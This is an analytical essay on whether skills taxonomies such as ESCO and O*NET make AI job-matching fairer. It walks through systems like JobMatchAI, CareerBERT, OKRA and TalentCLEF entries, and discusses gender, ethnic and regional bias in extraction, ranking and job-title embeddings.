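Suppose Amina, the invented volunteer who keeps her mosque's accounts, uploads her résumé to a careers site that uses ESCO. She also worked as a receptionist before a long break to raise her children, and she speaks Somali. *JobMatchAI* (Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which ordinary software calculates the ranking and a language model only explains it.

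The site first extracts Amina's skills, which might include bookkeeping, spreadsheets, customer service and Somali. If the later steps use only this list, her name, the mosque and the reason for her career break are left out. But the extractor may miss skills from unpaid work or skills she describes in unusual words. In a test on 45 résumés, JobMatchAI's extractor found only 12% of the skills present, though 94% of those it extracted were correct. When an extractor finds so few, small differences in how people describe themselves could decide which skills they get credit for. Vyas and colleagues did not test whether JobMatchAI's extractor misses more skills for some groups than for others.

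Next, the site maps each phrase to a standard entry, so that "did the books" becomes "bookkeeping". In *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction*, Sun (2026) built a system that does this for Chinese job advertisements. It discards sentences that don't mention a skill, computes an embedding for each of the others, and finds the ESCO skills with the nearest embeddings. Its F1 score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, so errors were common. Mapping can also work across languages. In *Multilingual Skill Extraction for Job Vacancy–Job Seeker Matching in Knowledge Graphs*, Kavas, Serra-Vidal and Wanner (2025) align the skills in CVs and vacancies through ESCO's standard labels.

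Mapping removes clues in a person's wording, such as the German words for "specialist" that revealed gender in résumés written by chatbots. It does not remove languages, because ESCO lists them as skills, so Somali would stay on Amina's list. Tan and colleagues found that languages alone can be enough for a model to identify a candidate's ethnicity.

The site then retrieves jobs. JobMatchAI runs three searches at once: one matches words, one compares embeddings, and one follows links between related skills in a knowledge graph, which is a network of candidates, jobs, skills, places and companies. The graph search can connect Amina's bookkeeping to a payroll job whose listing never mentions bookkeeping, and it can do this without her name. But the search query also includes keywords and named entities, such as companies and places, so the name of an employer that hints at religion or ethnicity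 could still end up in the query.

Rosenberger, Wolfrum and colleagues (2025) trained *CareerBERT*, a German-language model, on ESCO entries and job advertisements from EURES, the European job portal. The model places résumés and ESCO occupations in the same embedding space and recommends the occupations nearest to each résumé. ESCO standardises how the occupations are described, but the model still embeds the résumé's text with any name or proxy for gender or race left in it.

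### How the ranking adds up

JobMatchAI ranks jobs by a weighted sum of six factors, each scored from 0 to 1, and users can change the weights. The last column of the table lists ways that information about identity could still affect the scores. These are inferences from what each factor measures, and nobody has tested them in this system.

| Factor | Default weight | Possible route for identity |
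|---|---|---|
| Skill match | 0.35 | Languages, or skills the extractor missed |
| Experience level | 0.25 | Lower seniority after a career break |
| Location | 0.15 | Groups living in different areas |
| Salary | 0.10 | Lower pay expectations |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.10 | Wording in the embedded text |
| Company preference | 0.05 | Different choices of industry |

The salary factor compares the salary a person expects with the middle of the job's pay range. Born and colleagues found that models advise women to seek lower salaries than men. If women follow that advice, they will enter lower expectations than men, and their rankings may differ for that reason alone.

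To calculate the skill match, the system divides the number of skills the person and the job share by the number of distinct skills across both lists, then adds a bonus for related skills. Suppose a payroll job requires five skills and Amina's list contains four of them and no others. Ignoring the bonus, her skill match is 4/5, or 0.80. If the extractor misses one of the four, her skill match falls to 3/5, or 0.60, and her total score falls by 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07. Embedding similarity would have to fall by 0.70 to lower her score as much, so in this example the skill list matters far more than stray wording.

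If the extractor finds all four skills and also Somali, the skill match is 4/6, or about 0.67, and her total falls by nearly 0.05. An otherwise identical applicant who speaks only English keeps a skill match of 0.80. The formula doesn't use ethnicity, but it would lower a Somali speaker's score for knowing a language the job doesn't require. Dividing by the number of required skills would avoid this.

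Finally, the language model writes a short explanation from the six scores and the links in the graph that produced them, without seeing the résumé. It can't change the ranking or invent reasons from Amina's background. This prevents the problem that Karvonen and Marks found, in which a model reached different decisions on identical résumés and gave a plausible reason for each. But errors in the scores carry over into the explanation. If the extractor missed her bookkeeping, the explanation will wrongly list it as a skill she lacks.

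### Accurate and traceable is not the same as fair

JobMatchAI's best results are for traceability. Vyas and colleagues checked 95 of its explanations and found no unsupported claims. When a factor scored below 0.5, the explanation mentioned the weakness 95% of the time, but only 71% of all explanations mentioned the strongest factor.

The evidence for greater accuracy is weaker. On a test set of 1,283 New York City government jobs, the full system scored 0.81 for the quality of its top ten results and a simple word search scored 0.76, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be zero. The full system also found only 35% of the relevant jobs in its first 100 results, while the word search found 57%. Someone using the full system might see better results at the top of the list but miss some suitable jobs.

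None of these tests compared groups of people. Vyas and colleagues state that no bias audit exists for candidates with non-traditional careers, and recommend checking whether the skill graph disadvantages them. Rosenberger and colleagues report that CareerBERT outperformed other embedding methods and did well when HR experts judged its recommendations for real résumés. Both results measure relevance, and a system can recommend relevant jobs to most people while serving one group worse.

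Traceability doesn't require a taxonomy either. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in commercial use that rates each candidate on eight named features, such as job title, seniority and certifications. The platform that supplies the data first removes names and explicitly stated protected attributes. Recruiters agreed with 96% of the 927 ratings on which they recorded a view. Agreement would probably have been lower if they hadn't already seen the tool's ratings, because people tend to follow recommendations.

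One of the eight features rates how recently a candidate used the job's main skills, and its lowest rating covers anything more than three years old. A recruiter can see why a parent returning to work after four years scored badly, but that doesn't show whether the rule is fair. Chekin and colleagues did not audit the tool for bias, and they warn that proxies may remain in the text and that the tool may have inherited bias from the language model that labelled its training data.

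Traceable scores make an audit easier, though someone still has to carry it out. If Amina ranks below a similar man, an auditor can compare their six scores and find out whether the difference came from skills, location or salary. A single verdict from a language model has no such breakdown.

### Skill lists that follow the gender divide

A system that ignores names can still recommend mostly female jobs to women. *Gender mobility in the labor market with skills-based matching models* (Adhikari, Vethman and colleagues, 2023) turned the work activities that O*NET lists for each occupation into numbers in three ways: counting words, averaging word embeddings, and embedding whole sentences with a language model. All three methods placed occupations with similar shares of women near one another. With the language model, for example, machinists, dishwashers and roofers fell into a mostly male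 cluster, and dental assistants, registered nurses and respiratory therapists into a mostly female one.

Adhikari and colleagues then simulated job seekers. For each occupation, they drew five activities at random and had matching software find the ten other occupations that best fit those activities. The share of women in the original occupation correlated with the average share in those ten, at 0.57 to 0.72 across nine versions of the software. So a nurse who followed the suggestions would probably move to another mostly female occupation.

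They present this as a risk of using language models to interpret skills. But one of the word-counting versions had the highest correlation, and counting words involves no training text from which to learn stereotypes, so much of the pattern must come from the lists themselves. The pattern isn't necessarily a fault in the lists, since nurses and respiratory therapists both care for patients, and a nurse may well find it easier to become a respiratory therapist than a roofer.

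The more accurate versions also tended to reproduce more segregation, with a correlation of about 0.85 across the nine. This is partly because the study counted a match as correct when both sets of activities came from the same occupation, which gave higher scores to software that kept people in the kind of work they already did. Adhikari and colleagues had no records of real job changes, which would show how many nurses succeed in quite different work.

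The two goals conflicted only partly. When the researchers replaced the standard similarity measure in the best word-counting version with one learned from examples, the correlation with the share of women fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Accuracy (the chance that the software scores a good match above a bad one) fell only from 0.94 to 0.90. An employment service that wants to widen people's options might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy.

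A test of equal treatment would not detect this kind of segregation, since a male nurse and a female nurse with the same skills get the same ten suggestions. It shows up when the jobs recommended to women are compared with those recommended to men, because most nurses are women. Skills-based matching can therefore stop a model from steering an individual by gender while leaving the division of labour between men and women much as it was.

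Skills common in women's work may also get too little credit. Adhikari and colleagues cite research that attributes part of the lower pay in mostly female occupations to the low value and visibility of the skills involved. If résumés and advertisements mention those skills less often, software that counts skills will give them less credit. Adhikari and colleagues did not test whether O*NET describes such skills less fully than others.

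### "Abogado" and "abogada"

In many languages a job title reveals the person's gender. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) tested five embedding models on the masculine and feminine forms of the same titles in Spanish, German, French and Portuguese. For each form, the models ranked a long list of other titles by how well they matched it. If gender made no difference, the two rankings from each model would be identical.

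The matches for the masculine and feminine forms of a job title were never identical. The widest gap in Spanish for one of the models was between *abogado* and *abogada*, the words for a male and a female lawyer. The top 20 matches for *abogado* included two junior titles, with words such as "assistant" or "associate", and the rest were kinds of lawyer. The top 20 for *abogada* included eight junior titles, one of them for an intern. A woman searching under her own job title could therefore get less senior suggestions than a man.

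García-Sardiña and colleagues chose this pair because it was the worst, so it is not typical. Spelling may also explain part of the difference. The ranked titles seem to have been in the masculine form, so a title such as *abogado penalista* (criminal lawyer) shares a whole word with *abogado* but not with *abogada*. *Asistente* and *ayudante*, which both mean "assistant", have the same form for both genders. An employer that stored every title in both forms might see a smaller difference.

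Their overall measure is hard to interpret. It averages the share of titles that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on to the end of the list. The models scored between 0.89 and 0.95, where 1 means the rankings are identical. But two rankings of 2,600 titles could have completely different top 20s and still score 0.99. The score also shows only that the rankings differ, not whether women or men do worse.

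One remedy is to translate job titles into English first, since *abogado* and *abogada* both become "lawyer". Rodriguez and colleagues did this in TalentCLEF, a public competition for job-matching software. According to *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (2025), their system produced identical rankings for masculine and feminine titles but was the least accurate of those listed.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested their system with and without ESCO. In one version, software used ESCO to narrow the list of titles before Llama 3.3 70B ranked them. In the other, Llama ranked the whole list. Adding ESCO raised average accuracy from 0.15 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They did not compare the two versions for gender bias. Both versions translated the titles first, so there was little gender bias left for ESCO to correct.

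Other teams had stable rankings without translating. AlexU-NLP trained its model partly on extra ESCO data, scored 0.976 for stability and was the most accurate team overall. But TechWolf scored 0.971 with its own labour-market data, so ESCO was not essential for stable rankings. Zhang and van der Goot (2025), in *NLPnorth @ TalentCLEF 2025*, used ESCO titles and descriptions as extra data, and their rankings were identical for both genders. The competition's organisers attribute this to a classification-based system, but Zhang and van der Goot report that prompting was their best method for this task, so it is unclear what produced the result.

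### Plain language and rural addresses

Standard occupation and skill entries help most when software can connect them to the way people write. Lavado and Zejnilovic, in *Building Job Seekers’ Profiles*, tested this on Job Market Finland, the Finnish public employment service's online platform. Job seekers describe themselves in their own words, and a tool suggests seven ESCO occupations and 20 ESCO skills to add to their profiles. The platform then uses these occupations and skills to match job seekers with vacancies.

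Lavado and Zejnilovic took ESCO's descriptions of 63 occupations, removed the job titles and rewrote them in the first person. They used ChatGPT to make a simpler and a more complex version of each, then had Gemini improve the simple one, as a job seeker might. The table shows the average position at which the tool suggested the right occupation, counted as 8 if the occupation was missing, and how many of the tool's 20 suggested skills were right.

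| Description | Position of the right occupation | Right skills |
|---|---|---|
| ESCO's own wording | 1.79 | 5.84 |
| Complex | 2.70 | 5.67 |
| Simple | 3.49 | 5.02 |
| Simple, then improved by Gemini | 4.52 | 4.92 |

Complex language produced better occupation suggestions than simple language. Gemini's version did worst, though its difference from the simple version could be due to chance, as could all the differences in skill suggestions. The tool worked best for people whose wording resembled ESCO's. The simple and complex versions were about equally similar in meaning to the original, while Gemini's was less similar, which may be why its polish didn't help. Asking a language model to rewrite the text in ESCO's own terms might work better, but Lavado and Zejnilovic did not try that.

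The study did not compare men with women or one ethnic group with another. Still, people who write in a second language or had less schooling are more likely to use simple words, so the tool could disadvantage some migrants even if it has no information about where they come from. The tool used word2vec, an older embedding method, and a newer one might handle plain language better.

Adding structure can improve recommendations for everyone and still leave a gap. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2025) built *OKRA*, a recommender that combines the text of CVs and vacancies with a knowledge graph of skills, education and ISCO's hierarchy of jobs. On data from a Dutch recruitment company, it scored 0.77 for the quality of its top ten recommendations, compared with 0.41 for the best text-only model.

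OKRA and the text-only model both scored lower for rural candidates than for urban ones, by 0.066 and 0.067 respectively. Because OKRA scored much higher overall, its gap was proportionally smaller, and rural candidates were better off with it than with the text-only model. But two other text-only models had almost no gap or slightly favoured rural candidates, so using the graph did not guarantee equal service. OKRA also under-recommended rural employers, which posted 66% of the vacancies but received about 60% of its recommendations.

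Schellingerhout and colleagues tested fairness only by region, which is not a stand-in for gender or race. A large gain in accuracy did not remove the regional gap, which is a reason to measure gender and racial gaps directly.

### The closest thing to a direct test

TalentCLEF's 2026 competition came closest to testing whether taxonomies make candidate assessment fairer. Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026*, gave teams 40 job descriptions and 476 invented résumés in each of English and Spanish. They also made masculine and feminine versions of the same records, changing only details such as names and job titles, and measured how much each system's ranking changed. The table shows some of the results, and 1 is the best possible score in both number columns.

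| Team | Use of structured knowledge | Stability between genders | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| classum | Skills and tasks extracted from the text | 0.990 | 0.714 |
| HR_NLP | No graph | 0.952 | 0.561 |
| Skillberg.app | Its own graph of jobs and skills | 0.934 | 0.650 |
| DevoMatcher | ESCO graph adjusts the ranking | 0.909 | 0.599 |
| QTPride | ESCO graph combined with full text | 0.884 | 0.663 |
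| bipboopbipboop | No graph | 0.873 | 0.653 |
| Organisers' baseline | No graph | 0.785 | 0.383 |

The two systems that used ESCO's graph came fifth and sixth of the 11 teams for stability. Both beat the baseline, but so did most teams without a graph, including HR_NLP, which ranked above both. QTPride combined its ESCO ranking with one based on the full text, which still contained the names and gendered titles. DevoMatcher also masked demographic details, so its score doesn't isolate ESCO's effect.

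Classum's result is the most encouraging for describing candidates only by their skills. Its system extracted profiles of each candidate's skills and tasks, and Gasco and colleagues suggest that this made names and gendered titles matter less. They add that combining many models may also have made its rankings more stable. Classum's two scores come from different entries, though the entry with stable rankings was also the most accurate at matching English vacancies with Spanish résumés.

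Stability is a limited standard of fairness. If Gasco and colleagues used the same formula as García-Sardiña and colleagues, two rankings of 476 résumés could have entirely different top 20s and still score 0.94. A perfectly stable ranking can also undervalue a career break or volunteer work, because these details were the same in both versions. The test covered gender but not race.

The competition also compared whole systems, which differed in their models, training, ranking methods and use of ESCO. To test whether a taxonomy makes matching fairer, researchers would have to run one system on the same candidates under different names, giving it the full résumé, the résumé without the name, and only a list of standard skills. They would need to report who gained and lost places near the top of the ranking, and whether the best candidates still came first.
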